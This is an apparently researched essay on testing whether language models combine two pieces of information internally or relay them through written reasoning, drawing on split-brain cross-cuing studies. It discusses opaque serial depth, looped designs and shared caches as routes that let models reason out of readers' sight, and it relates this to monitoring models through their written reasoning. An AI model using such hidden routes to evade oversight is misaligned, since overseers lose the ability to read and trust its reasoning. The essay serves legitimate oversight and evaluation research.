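Merrill and Sabharwal studied how the number of steps a transformer writes before answering affects which problems it can solve. Earlier work had shown that without such steps, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight, and they knew of no concrete problem where it would help. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states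 as it reads. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its internal states.

These limits have held up. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰, whereas unlimited chain of thought lets them simulate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. In the usual proofs, the transformer records the machine's state and memory as tokens. This is a very pure form of relay through outputs, since each step depends on what earlier steps wrote.

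These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, and they describe what some setting of the weights could do, which may be more than a trained model does. Comparing two years is a small task of fixed size, so the theory doesn't imply that a model has to write the years down first. The depth argument becomes useful when a question needs a long chain of dependent steps. If a model reliably answers such questions, and the chain is too long for one pass and has no shortcut, then the model must have fed some intermediate result back into its first layer.

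#### Measuring the depth more exactly

Counting layers is only a rough guide, because a layer in one design may do more than a layer in another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest path that does not pass through anything a person could interpret, such as a written token. Adding n numbers contributes about log₂ n to the depth, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on. At maximum text length, the depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. These figures are upper bounds on the serial computation the models could do between tokens, not measurements of what they do.

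Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for their own version of the measure in a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where d is the width of the states, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of about 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100 to this, while doubling the number of layers adds 8,600. A longer prompt therefore gives the model hardly any more serial depth, but each token it writes gives it another full pass.

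Sheffield and colleagues count text as a break in the path even when the model sends it to another agent or stores it as a memory. They also count written reasoning that has become garbled in training, partly because they want a measure that developers can apply before training starts. Anyone testing for cross-cuing should count garbled text too, because relay works whenever a later pass can use the tokens, whether or not a person can follow them.

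### Where the supposed division lies

If a tester puts both contents in one prompt, nothing in the model corresponds to the cut in a patient's brain. Every later token can attend to both contents directly, starting at the first layer. Suppose the prompt gives Brandt's year as 1871 and Reyk's as 1868. A model that repeats both years before it answers is copying out something it could already read. Copying may still help, and a token that can read both contents doesn't necessarily use them together. But the two contents can meet in the model without the repeated years, whereas the frown may have been the only way for them to meet in the patient.

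A tester who suspects relay through outputs must therefore identify which part of the system lacks a content until the system writes it down. The division could be between separate instances of a model, or between the late and early layers of one model.

#### Between instances with separate contexts

A tester can give Brandt's year to one running copy of a model and Reyk's to another, and let the two exchange messages. Neither copy can attend to the other's prompt. This is the closest match to a split brain. If the copies share nothing else, such as a file, they are separated more completely than the hemispheres are by surgery, which can leave some fibres intact. The contents have to be new, because both copies normally have the same weights and so already share any fact learned in training.

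This division leaves little doubt about the source of a correct combined answer. Copies that exchange no messages can do no better than chance on a well-balanced question, so if they do better with messages, the messages carried the information. The same kind of division can arise within a single agent when its software replaces a long context with a written summary. Later steps cannot use whatever the summary leaves out unless the agent has saved it somewhere else.

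A tester with full access to a model could also try to separate the two contents within one context, but masking attention between tokens about Brandt and tokens about Reyk would not be enough, because a later token could still attend to both. The tester would have to block every path that brings the two together except the written words, and make the model process those words afresh, without the cached states from the side that wrote them. The result would be two separate contexts that exchange text, so it is simpler to run two instances.

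#### Between a late result and the early layers

Two-hop questions can reveal a division of work between a model's layers. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, give the example of working out when Barack's wife was born from two facts: his wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. They summarise a 2024 study in which Wang and colleagues trained transformers on artificial facts. The lower layers found the bridge entity, which corresponds to Michelle in the example, and the upper layers used it to retrieve the second fact.

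Biran and colleagues found a similar order in pretrained models in 2024. When they copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, the models correctly answered up to 66% of the questions they had previously failed. In those cases, the necessary information apparently became available only after the layers that could have used it. Writing "his wife is Michelle" would also return the bridge entity to the first layers, but through an output.

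This division, unlike a surgical cut, can depend on how the model learned a particular fact. Venuto and Venuto trained an eight-layer model on a set of artificial facts and on two-hop questions that used only 95% of them. The model learned the other 5% as single facts, but its accuracy was near zero on two-hop questions made from them. The researchers then trained a model that also saw every fact in the position where the second fact of a two-hop question would appear. This model eventually learned to answer the held-out questions, with the same number of layers and no extra two-hop examples. Showing a model only the held-out 5% of facts in that position was not enough.

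The model was small and the data artificial, so the same training method may not work on a large model. The experiment still shows that a model can fail to combine two facts even when it has enough layers. A tester who claims that a late result cannot reach the operation that needs it has to show this for the particular model and, ideally, for the particular facts, because another pair of facts may meet in the same model.

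### Loops that produce no text

Some models can send internal states back to earlier layers without writing them out as text. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so looping all of them k times multiplies the depth by k. COCONUT, a design from Meta, feeds the final state back into the first layer in place of a token. The model in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* feeds back both the final state and the chosen token. In tests at one billion parameters, such models matched or approached standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, which gives developers a reason to adopt the idea.

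In any of these designs, a result computed in the late layers can reach the early layers without passing through an output. Forbidding written reasoning does not block this route. Success in an answer-only condition would still be evidence against relay through text, but it would no longer show that the two contents met in a single pass through the layers.

The opaque serial depth that such a loop adds can depend on whether people can interpret what passes through it. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it over as many as 48 steps, passing internal vectors as well as tokens from one step to the next. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model's opaque serial depth is roughly 48 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people cannot interpret the intermediate steps, and about 1.1 times if they can.

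Outsiders may not know whether a commercial model has a loop. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, September 2026) covers reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has one. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the model's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, the depth is limited, but a tester still does not know which paths exist. This matters because, in one looped design, the passes share a cache, so an early pass at one token can read the results of a late pass at the token before, and the depth grows with the length of the text.

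Separate instances can also have hidden connections. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that companies disclose whether their agents communicate through internal states, store shared memories in that form or receive parts of each other's key-value caches. Any of these would connect two instances internally, much like fibres left uncut in split-brain surgery.

### The routes and how to close them

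| Route | What it carries | Does it pass through an output? | How a tester can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up the layers at one token | The token's full state | No | Only by altering the network |
| Attention to earlier tokens | Cached keys and values, upwards only | No | Put the two contents in separate contexts |
| A written token that returns to the first layer | At most about 16.6 bits per token with a vocabulary of 100,000 | Yes | Require an immediate one-token answer |
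| Cached states at the positions of written tokens | Internal results that the words may not express | Only in part: writing creates the positions, but the words need not carry the content | Require an immediate one-token answer, with no filler tokens |
| Messages, summaries, stored notes and shared files | Text | Yes | Withhold them |
| Looped layers, or states fed back to earlier layers | Internal states | No | Switch the loop off, which requires control of the model |
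| Caches or internal memories shared between instances | Internal states | No | Give each instance its own cache and memory |

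## Deciding whether relay through outputs counts as joint access

Whether a tester should close all of these routes depends on the claim they want to make. Suppose a company always lets its model write out its reasoning, and wants to know whether the model applies both a customer's contract and the company's refund policy when it decides on a refund. If the model writes down the relevant terms of each and then applies them together, it has done what the company wanted to test, so relay through outputs is not a confound. It is a confound for a researcher who studies whether people can supervise a model by reading its reasoning. That researcher needs to know whether the model can combine information without writing anything down, because a reader may miss such a combination, and relay lets the model reach the right answer without this ability.

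Philosophers have disagreed in a similar way about split-brain patients since the 1970s. When outward cues combine what the two hemispheres know, one could say that a single mind is using an unusual connection, or that two minds are cooperating. The dispute is largely about consciousness, but it also concerns where a system ends and what kind of link makes two parts belong to it. A tester has to take a position on these last two questions before calling relay a confound.

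### Why outward cues might not unite a mind

Split-brain patients behave almost normally in daily life, and their striking failures appear mainly in the laboratory. The philosophers Charles Marks and Michael Tye concluded that a patient's consciousness is unified most of the time and splits only during experiments. Thomas Nagel had already objected to this idea in 1971. Downey reports that Nagel pointed out that an experiment does not change the patient's anatomy, so a second mind that appeared only for the session would need a better explanation than its convenience for the theory. Nagel added that patients show both unified and divided behaviour in the same session, because they act largely as one individual except towards the few stimuli that reach the hemispheres separately. If two minds can cooperate that well during an experiment, they could also be doing so the rest of the time.

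In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, Bayne states the main premise that the structure of experience depends only on the structure of the brain, which does not fundamentally change when a patient leaves the laboratory. On this internalist view, a head movement or a spoken word can give a hemisphere new information, but it cannot turn two streams of consciousness into one.

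Bayne considers one way around the argument, which is that an experiment's demands might split one stream of consciousness into two by changing the brain's activity but not its wiring. He finds this unpromising because demanding tasks don't normally split anyone's consciousness. But the people he has in mind still have a corpus callosum, so this reply is not decisive.

Internalists can disagree about the number of minds. Nagel found every possible count unacceptable. Bayne proposes a single stream of consciousness that switches between the hemispheres, so that the patient is conscious of "key" or of "ring" but never of both at once. Volz and colleagues think there are two streams. They point out that the right hemisphere can match a picture it cannot name to a written word, remember the picture for a later comparison, and start a suitable action without the speaking hemisphere's knowledge.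 They think the streams may interact closely through cues and through paths below the cortex.

Volz and colleagues also object to treating cross-cuing as mere cheating, because it lets patients integrate information without a direct neural connection and considerably improves their lives. One can therefore deny that cues unite a mind and still credit the patient with a real ability. The same goes for a model that relays information through its written reasoning.

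Another of Bayne's arguments applies to models with little change. Some people who believe in two streams explain patients' normal daily behaviour by saying that the patient can turn towards whatever matters, so both hemispheres usually end up with the same information. Bayne doubts that this is enough, because the same content may lead to different behaviour in each hemisphere, depending on what else that hemisphere is considering. Likewise, two instances of a model could read the same transcript and both have access to the two birth years, yet act in conflicting ways because the rest of their contexts differ. Sharing a transcript therefore doesn't make them one system.

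### Why they might

Externalists think that things outside the brain can be part of a mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for this in 1998 with the parity principle. Roughly, if something in the world does a job we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process.

Susan Hurley used similar reasoning in a 1998 book, which Downey discusses at length. She started from people born without a corpus callosum, who do as well as anyone else on split-brain tests. She accepted that they probably rely on other connections inside the brain, but she imagined someone who had used outward means since birth, such as tilting the head to give both hemispheres the same information. The head movement would do the same job as the corpus callosum, so she saw no principled reason to count only the callosum as part of what unifies perception. She claimed only that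 such a person is possible.

A head tilt can let both hemispheres see the same object, whereas in Gazzaniga's experiment the left hemisphere had to infer the colour from the frown. So Hurley's comparison with the corpus callosum is more convincing for the tilt than for cues like the frown.

Hurley distinguished deliberate cues from automatic ones. By her criterion, a patient who deliberately tilts her head to inform the other hemisphere gives evidence of two centres of consciousness cooperating. If she tilts it automatically, without realising it, the movement may be part of the machinery of a single centre. Hurley thought that patients who use cues soon after surgery do so deliberately, but that the cues could later become automatic.

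Downey argues that this happens. He proposes that patients learn a skill he calls "constitutive cross-cueing", in which outward cues become part of what makes their perception unified. He describes the learning with Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's five-stage account of skill, which runs from a novice who deliberately follows rules to an expert who acts without thinking. He assigns a patient to each stage, with N.G., who paused to point with her chin, as the novice and C.C. as the expert, because eight years after surgery C.C. could often identify objects from very slight cues. Downey takes C.C.'s verbal IQ of 65 as a reason to doubt that he was working out the cues deliberately.

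If Downey is right, an experiment that blocks cues is like a second, temporary split-brain operation. This answers Nagel's first objection, because something relevant does change in the laboratory, though outside the brain. The second objection is harder to answer. During an experiment the hemispheres still share most information and fail to share only a few flashed stimuli, so unity would be at most partly lost.

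### Does it matter whether a cue is automatic?

Downey acknowledges that Hurley assumed, without argument, that the difference between automatic and deliberate cues matters. His own argument is that the contents of each hemisphere guide thought, action and speech separately as long as the cuing is deliberate. Once it becomes automatic, he argues, the two hemispheres and the cues form one system, in which all the contents guide behaviour jointly.

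This argument depends on the contents guiding behaviour jointly, which is different from the cue being automatic. L.B. knew that he was counting, yet this deliberate strategy gave his left hemisphere the exact digit. C.C.'s cues, which Downey considers automatic, sometimes led him to an answer that was related to the object but wrong, so an automatic cue may convey only part of a content. Practice could make cues both more automatic and more informative, in which case automaticity would accompany integration without explaining it.

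The patients in Pinto's 2017 study are a harder case for Downey. He suggests that they could report stimuli seen by either hemisphere because they had almost completely mastered constitutive cross-cuing. But they still could not compare stimuli across the midline, which they should have been able to do if cues were doing what the corpus callosum normally does. Downey replies that imperfect cross-cuing is still cross-cuing. This fairly defends his claim that cues were involved, but it does not show that the cues had made the two contents jointly available.

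The evidence for the five stages is also thin. Downey takes them from five patients instead of following one patient from novice to expert, and split-brain patients differ in surgery and earlier brain injuries as well as experience. He treats N.G.'s ability to stop moving her head when asked as a sign that she had been moving it deliberately, but people can often suppress a habit once someone points it out. He calls his use of these examples speculative, and suggests recording patients' head and eye movements soon after surgery and again later. If his account is right, these movements should change markedly. Such a change would be good evidence that cuing is a learned skill, but the skill might still belong to two cooperating minds.

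Hurley's criterion also seems to apply to some pairs of people. Two dancers who have worked together for many years might each see only half of the stage, one the left and the other the right. Without noticing, each shifts weight slightly in response to what they see and adjusts to the other's movements. These cues are automatic, so the criterion suggests that the dancers might have a single centre of consciousness.

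Michael Lockwood raised a similar objection using conjoined twins, and Downey discusses several replies. One is to add a condition, such as requiring the parts to be physically close enough to coordinate very precisely. Another is to accept that groups can be conscious in a unified way. Downey leaves the question open. Physical closeness would be a poor condition for language models, because two instances can run on the same chip and exchange no information. The connection between the parts would be a better criterion.

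### Two minds in one person

Schechter's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018) begins with three claims that cannot all be true: a split-brain patient has two minds, a split-brain patient is one person, and every person has exactly one mind. Most philosophers have rejected one of the first two, but Schechter rejects the third. She argues that in at least some patients, including J.W. and L.B., each hemisphere is associated with its own thinker, and that these two thinkers are parts of one person. She does not think this is true of N.G., whose hemispheres seem less independent.

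Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, sets out one of Schechter's arguments for two minds. It holds that experiences are unified within each hemisphere but not across them. Each unified set belongs to its own perspective, and each subject has exactly one perspective, so there must be two subjects. Schechter's evidence includes patients who can identify an object in each hand but cannot say whether they are of the same kind. Salisbury replies that the hemispheres may still be unified in other ways. For example, both might register that an object is present even if they cannot share what it is.

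Schechter's distinction between direct and indirect interaction is the part of her account most useful to a tester. She argues that people are led to think of two minds by cases where one hemisphere's mental states seem able to affect the other's only indirectly. Some direct interaction remains below the cortex, but she does not consider it substantial.

This distinction groups cues differently from Hurley's. Schechter mentions that patients automatically move their eyes towards something they glimpse on the left, which brings part of it into the right half of the visual field. She also describes a patient who might use his left forefinger to trace the letters C-A-T on the back of his right hand, which looks more like a deliberate strategy. Hurley's criterion would separate these two cases, but both interactions are indirect because the information reaches the other hemisphere through a movement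 and the senses.

We can describe such a route without deciding how many minds are involved. In an experiment Roger Sperry reported in 1968, a patient saw a dollar sign on the left and a question mark on the right. With his eyes closed, he drew a dollar sign with his left hand but said he had drawn a question mark. He corrected himself as soon as he opened his eyes. Schechter traces the information from the right hemisphere to the hand, onto the paper, and then into the left hemisphere. Keeping the patient's eyes closed is also a control, since it shows that the speaking hemisphere did not have the content until it saw the drawing.

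Salisbury goes further and argues that the number of minds may depend on one's purpose in counting them, so it may be useful to treat the same patient as one mind in some contexts and as two in others. Testers can take the same attitude to language models. They need to say which system they are testing and which route joined the contents, but not how many minds the system contains.

### Written reasoning as part of the model, or as a message

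An internalist could argue that writing out its reasoning can't give a model a new internal connection, because its weights stay the same, just as leaving the laboratory doesn't restore a patient's severed corpus callosum. This is true of the weights, but written tokens also add internal states that the model can use when processing later tokens. A tester who wants to count only what is inside the model should therefore say whether those states are included.

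Hurley's criterion at first seems to favour treating the written reasoning as part of the model, because the model reads it back automatically. Ordinary text generation requires the model to process what it has already written, whereas N.G. could stop pointing with her chin.

However, the model might write down both birth years when it has room to reason but leave them out when a tester asks for an immediate answer. Downey treated N.G.'s ability to stop when asked as evidence that her cue was deliberate. By that standard, writing down the years is also deliberate, although reading them back is automatic. Hurley's distinction was meant for people, who can be aware of some of their actions and unaware of others. There is no agreed way to draw it for a language model, so it gives no clear answer about written reasoning.

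Written reasoning also resembles a message between two people, because a person can read it and another model can continue from it. A tester can change "1868" to "1878", and the next forward pass will receive the new year just as it would have received the old one. Nobody can pass a signal in the corpus callosum to another person's brain like this. But a frown is public too, and the examiner in Gazzaniga's experiment could have used it to work out the colour. If being public is enough to make something a message, many of the automatic cues that Hurley would count as part of one mind are messages as well. Schechter's distinction is easier to apply here, because attention inside the network is a direct route and written words are an indirect one, however automatically the model reads them.

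A tester can measure how much the first model's written reasoning could have contributed to its answer by giving the question and that reasoning to a second model. Suppose the second model has never learned when Brandt or Reyk was born, but can reliably compare two years typed into its prompt. If it answers "Reyk" as reliably as the first model, the text contained everything needed to combine the two contents. This shows only that relay was possible, because the first model might still have compared the years internally. If the second model does much worse, the first was probably using something that the text did not express in a form the second could use.

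Joint access may also exist for some purposes and not for others. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Eric Schwitzgebel starts from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to many processes at once. He argues that an AI system might have several workspaces that only partly overlap. A robot could send information about walking to one area and information about speech to another, with little connection between them. One experience could then be unified with a second, and the second with a third, even though the first and third are not unified with each other.

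A model may be able to use two people's birth years to say who was older, but fail to use them to decide whether they could have been at school together. Similarly, Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, allows that a patient who could say "key-ring" but not pick one out, or the reverse, might still have joint access to "key" and "ring", but to a lesser degree than other people. A test result should therefore name the operation that the system performed with the two contents, whether or not one believes the system is conscious.

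### Three claims a test might support

A correct answer to the question about Brandt and Reyk could be evidence for any of three claims, each of which needs different controls.

The most demanding claim is that both years were jointly available within one forward pass. To support it, the tester needs a conjunctive question and an answer-only condition, without filler tokens or tools. The answer must be a single token, because the first token of a longer answer could relay information to the next. If the model has a loop, the tester must switch it off or claim only that the model combined the years without passing them through text. A wrong answer would not prove that joint access was absent, since the model might have failed to retrieve one of the years. The tester should therefore also check that the model can give each year separately under the same conditions.

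Alternatively, the tester may claim that the model and its text together had joint access over time. Lövgren's definition of access unity allows this, because two contents can be jointly available for report, reasoning and action without appearing at the same moment. In his example, a woman notices a bad smell in her kitchen and hears buzzing flies. She could infer that some food had gone off even if she noticed the smell first and heard the flies later. Perrier and Bennett's criterion for agents is similarly permissive, because it counts text the agent has just written.

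The model can write freely in a test of this broader claim, but the tester still has to show that the answer depends on both contents. One way is to change each content separately at its source and check that the answer changes when it should. Both contents must still be available when the model answers, whether in its text or internally, and neither can have come from the tester's wording or another system. To claim that the written reasoning helped join the contents, the tester also needs a swap test. An answer that follows a replaced year shows that the model can use the year in the text. If the answer stays the same when it should change, the model may have relied on an internal copy, which would still be compatible with joint access by the model and its text together.

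The weakest claim is that separate parts cooperated to produce the answer. Testing it requires the controls used for two instances with separate contexts. The tester gives each instance one year that neither has seen before, ensures that they share no memory or cache, and compares their answers with and without messages.

Even if the messages prove necessary, the parts may have cooperated in more than one way. One instance may have read the other's message and compared the two years itself, and so had joint access by the time it answered. Or each may have contributed a separate piece to the final output, as J.W.'s hemispheres apparently did when he drew a bow and arrow. Asking for a single judgement that neither piece contains, such as who was born first, helps rule out the second. An externalist might still call a well-practised pair of instances one system and say that it had joint access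 over time. The tester would use the same controls but would have to say that the claim was about the pair, not about either instance before the messages arrived.

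## Choosing questions that a partial cue cannot answer

Who was born first depends on both birth years, but a process that has only one of them can still do well at answering. Suppose everyone in a test was born in the nineteenth century, with all years equally likely. A process that knows only that Brandt was born in 1805 should guess that she was born first, and it will usually be right. Over many pairs this strategy scores about 75%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. A tester could easily mistake that gap for evidence that a single process had access to both years.

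Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga (1994) found a split-brain patient, J.W., answering from a partial cue in *The disconnection syndrome*. They flashed one digit from 1 to 9 to each of his hemispheres and asked him to press the button on the side of the larger digit. A hemisphere that sees a 2 can guess that the other digit is larger, and one that sees an 8 can guess that its own is. Someone using this strategy perfectly would score 78%. J.W. scored 73% with his right hand and 78% with his left, and he told the experimenters that he was using it.

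They then used only pairs one unit apart, so that a 4 appeared equally often with a 3 and with a 5, and they did not score trials with a 1 or a 9. J.W.'s scores fell to 49.1% and 55.5%, neither significantly different from chance. He could still compare two digits shown to the same hemisphere, with over 95% accuracy when he used the hand on the same side as the digits. Other researchers had taken other patients' high scores on the larger-digit question as evidence that the hemispheres shared information about number. The strategy may explain part of that result but not all of it, because some of those scores were above 78%.

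### Listing, comparison and composite questions

A listing question, such as "Name both digits", doesn't require any cue. Each hemisphere can report its own digit, and the two reports together make a complete answer. J.W.'s drawings for "hot" and "dog" may have come about this way. A model can likewise write two birth years one at a time.

Two separate reports do not answer a comparison question, such as "Are the two digits the same?" But the question has only two possible answers, so even a crude cue helps a great deal.

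A question about which digit is larger may be answered correctly even without a cue. Seymour and colleagues speculate that L.B. may have done so well in other experiments because each hemisphere was readier to respond the larger its own digit was. The hemisphere with the larger digit would then press its button, and the answer would be correct even though neither hemisphere had learned the other's digit.

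In a composite question, the two contents together determine the answer, but either one alone leaves every answer as likely as before. Neither a strategy based on one content nor a contest between two hemispheres therefore does better than guessing.

### What one, two or three bits can do

Let A and B be whole numbers from 0 to 7, drawn independently, with each value equally likely. The answer is (A + B) mod 8, which means adding the numbers and subtracting 8 if the total is 8 or more. If A is 5 and B is 6, the total is 11 and the answer is 3.

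A process that has only the value of A, which is 5, cannot narrow down the answer. If B is 0 the answer is 5, if B is 1 it is 6, and so on, with each of the eight answers coming from exactly one value of B. Any guess has a 12.5% chance of being right. The same holds for a process that has only the value of B.

Now suppose the process with A also gets a one-bit cue about B, such as a frown whenever B is 4 or more. Four values of B remain possible, so the process is right 25% of the time. A two-bit cue leaves two values and raises the score to 50%, and a three-bit cue identifies B and allows a perfect score.

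More generally, if B has N equally likely values and the cue can take k distinguishable forms, then

best possible score = k / N, for k up to N.

This is because the process can at best pick one value of B for each form of the cue, and each pick is right for only one of the N values. How the forms are assigned to values of B makes no difference. If the frown meant only "B is 0", the process would always be right when the frown occurred and right one time in seven when it didn't, which is again 25% overall.

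If each content has only two possible values, a one-bit cue can convey it completely. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and the question asks for (A + B) mod 2. Knowing only one number gives 50% accuracy, but a one-bit cue about the other raises accuracy to 100%. Gazzaniga's experiment with red and green lights had the same weakness.

J.W.'s performance also depended on the size of the set. Seymour and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which he could name digits shown only to his right hemisphere, but only when the set contained no more than two items. He still could not say whether the same digits matched when one appeared on each side. They infer that his right hemisphere had prepared one of two spoken responses without passing the digit's identity to his left hemisphere.

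The table shows the best score for a process that has A and a cue about B. The scores for the same-or-different questions apply when half the trials are matches.

| Question | No cue | One bit | Two bits | Three bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name both numbers, with each side reporting its own | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same or different, two possible values | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same or different, eight possible values | 50% | 79% | 93% | 100% |
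| (A + B) mod 8 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

The 79% comes from a cue that reveals which half of the range contains B. If A is in the same half, the process answers "same", and otherwise it answers "different". It gets every match right, and the four-sevenths of mismatches in which A and B are in different halves.

A score of 25% on the modular sum is twice chance, and with enough trials it would be statistically significant. A tester who asked only whether the score beat chance would therefore mistake the effect of a one-bit cue for joint access. A better test compares the score with the highest score the suspected cue could produce. For example, a true success rate above 50% cannot come from a cue with only four distinguishable forms.

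The tester should also accept only one answer. In the colour experiment, a frown at a wrong first guess was enough to prompt a correction. This would not work directly for a modular sum, because a hemisphere that has only B cannot tell whether the spoken total is wrong. But if the patient thinks aloud and says what he takes B to be, that hemisphere can frown at a wrong value.

A composite question makes weaker cues nearly useless, but it doesn't protect against a cue that can carry the whole of B. L.B. seems to have been able to identify any of eight digits by counting, and a model can write B down. When a model reasons in writing, a composite question therefore has to be combined with controls on the writing itself.

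### Right answers that combine nothing

These calculations assume that A and B are independent and that all their values are equally likely. Real-world facts rarely meet those conditions, so a system may be able to take a shortcut and reach the right answer without combining the two contents.

One shortcut arises when the two ends of a chain of facts often occur together in training text. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Many texts mention both the song and Yoko Ono, so a model could have learned to link them directly, without retrieving John Lennon.

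Models may do something like this quite often. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) looked for the middle item in a small Llama 3 model by translating each layer's internal state into the words it most favoured. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym usually appeared among those words, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never did, even when the answer was correct. This method can miss a name stored in some other form, so the model may still have represented the director. Still, a correct answer to such a question is weak evidence that the model had both facts available together.

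A person can also score well by always giving the more common answer. If a tester shows every ordered pair of digits from 1 to 9 once, 72 of the 81 pairs are different, so always saying "different" is right 89% of the time. Seymour and colleagues showed each matching pair eight times as often as each non-matching pair, which made the two answers equally common.

Sometimes one content predicts the other. If a tester asks for the combined age of a married couple, a model with access to only one spouse's age can estimate the total well, because spouses tend to be similar in age. Drawing A and B independently at random prevents this, provided the tester keeps every pair, including those that look odd.

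#### Finding the shortcuts

The most direct check is to withhold one content and ask the question anyway. The model's score on the modular sum should fall to about 12.5% when the tester removes either A or B from the prompt. A score of 30% with B missing would mean that A, or the wording of the question, contained information about the answer.

Researchers can also add trials with no right answer. In the larger-digit experiment, Seymour and colleagues included trials with the same digit on both sides and told J.W. to guess. With his right hand, he chose the left side on 85% of these trials when the digit was 1 to 4, but on only 13% when it was 6 to 9, as he would if he were judging only by the digit on the right. His left-hand responses showed no such pattern. That doesn't rule out a one-digit strategy, because control of the left hand might have alternated between two hemispheres that were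 both using it, and their opposite choices would have cancelled out.

Each answer has to be equally common for every value of A and for every value of B. Balancing the answers overall is not enough, because in the larger-digit experiment the two buttons were correct equally often, yet one digit still revealed most of the answer. Using all 64 pairs of numbers from 0 to 7 equally often achieves the required balance.

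Withholding contents is harder when the model learned them in training, because the tester cannot blank out a fact stored in the weights. The tester can instead use invented facts, teaching one copy of a model that Brandt's locker number is 5, another that Reyk's is 6, and a third both facts in separate documents. Over many such pairs, the first two copies should score 12.5% on the modular sum of the two numbers. If the third does better, it must have used both facts. It may well have memorised that 5 and 6 make 11, but it would still need both numbers to know which sum to recall.

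Balesni and colleagues used this method with couples and birthplaces. For example, they taught models that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. No earlier text could have linked Russ to Showing. The tester can still reintroduce the shortcut by accident. When they put both facts in the same training document, models could answer without written reasoning, and one explanation they suggest is that the first name had become a direct predictor of the city.

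Invented facts can also make a model look less able than it is. The models could recall each of two invented facts learned in separate documents but could not combine them. They sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real, as when they learned a fictional person's favourite programming language and had to name the language's creator. No text had connected that person with that creator, so this mixed design excludes the same shortcut and is less likely to produce a misleading failure.

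Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a possible reason for such failures. They controlled which people appeared in combined questions during models' initial training. The models could later answer new combined questions about those people, but never about people who had appeared only in single facts. By default, a newly invented person also appears only in single facts, so a tester who gets a failure should try adding the contents to the prompt, or using one real fact, before concluding that the model cannot combine them.

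### Checking each content alone

The tester has to check item by item that the model can retrieve each content alone. Khandelwal and Pavlick, for example, analyse only items for which the model also answers each step correctly when asked separately. If a model retrieves 90% of the locker numbers and its misses are independent, it will have both numbers for only 81% of the pairs, so the 90% average overstates how well it could do on questions that need both.

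A model that passes this check may still fail to combine the contents. Karmim and colleagues found such failures even when accuracy on the single facts was 97%.

In patients, each hemisphere must also be able to do the task on its own. Otherwise, a failure across the midline may not mean that the hemispheres failed to share information. The patient D.R. was at chance when she judged whether digits on opposite sides were the same, but she was also at chance when both digits went to her right hemisphere. Seymour and colleagues concluded that her failure across the midline could not be interpreted, since her right hemisphere may not have understood the task. The equivalent check for a model is to put both numbers in the prompt and see whether it can do the sum.

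### Why the answer should be a single token

If the answer is longer than one token, the model can read the start of it before producing the rest. A model asked for (5 + 6) mod 8 might reply "11, so 3". The ordinary total, 11, is then in the text, and the last step needs neither 5 nor 6. Asked about the song, the model might reply "Lennon's wife, Yoko Ono", which puts the missing name, Lennon, in the text before the answer. Both replies are so short that a careless tester could count them as immediate answers.

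Even a question whose answer is a single number can fail to test joint access. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), a study of how models add, reports that they write sums from left to right and anticipate carries by looking only one digit ahead. To write the 4 of 438 as the first digit of 147 + 291, a model needs only the hundreds digits, 1 and 2, and the tens digits, 4 and 9, which produce a carry. If the model writes each digit as a separate token, a correct total could come from several operations, none of which used both numbers in full.

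Answers from 0 to 7 avoid this problem if each is a single token for the model. Models divide text differently, so a name that is one token for one model may be two for another. Balesni and colleagues chose names of people and cities that were single tokens for Llama 3. If longer answers are unavoidable, the tester can score only the first token and choose possible answers that all begin with different tokens.

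A tester who can read the model's probabilities doesn't need to let it write anything. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, took the valid answer with the highest probability as the model's answer. This also avoids marking a model wrong because it began with "The answer is".

### Keeping the operation within reach

The modular sum is well protected against cues, but some models cannot do it. Engels and colleagues found that two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, did very poorly on prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". Both models did much better when the sum was about the calendar. When asked for the month a given number of months after another, Llama answered 143 of 144 questions correctly and Mistral 125. For days of the week, Llama answered 29 of 49 correctly and Mistral 31.

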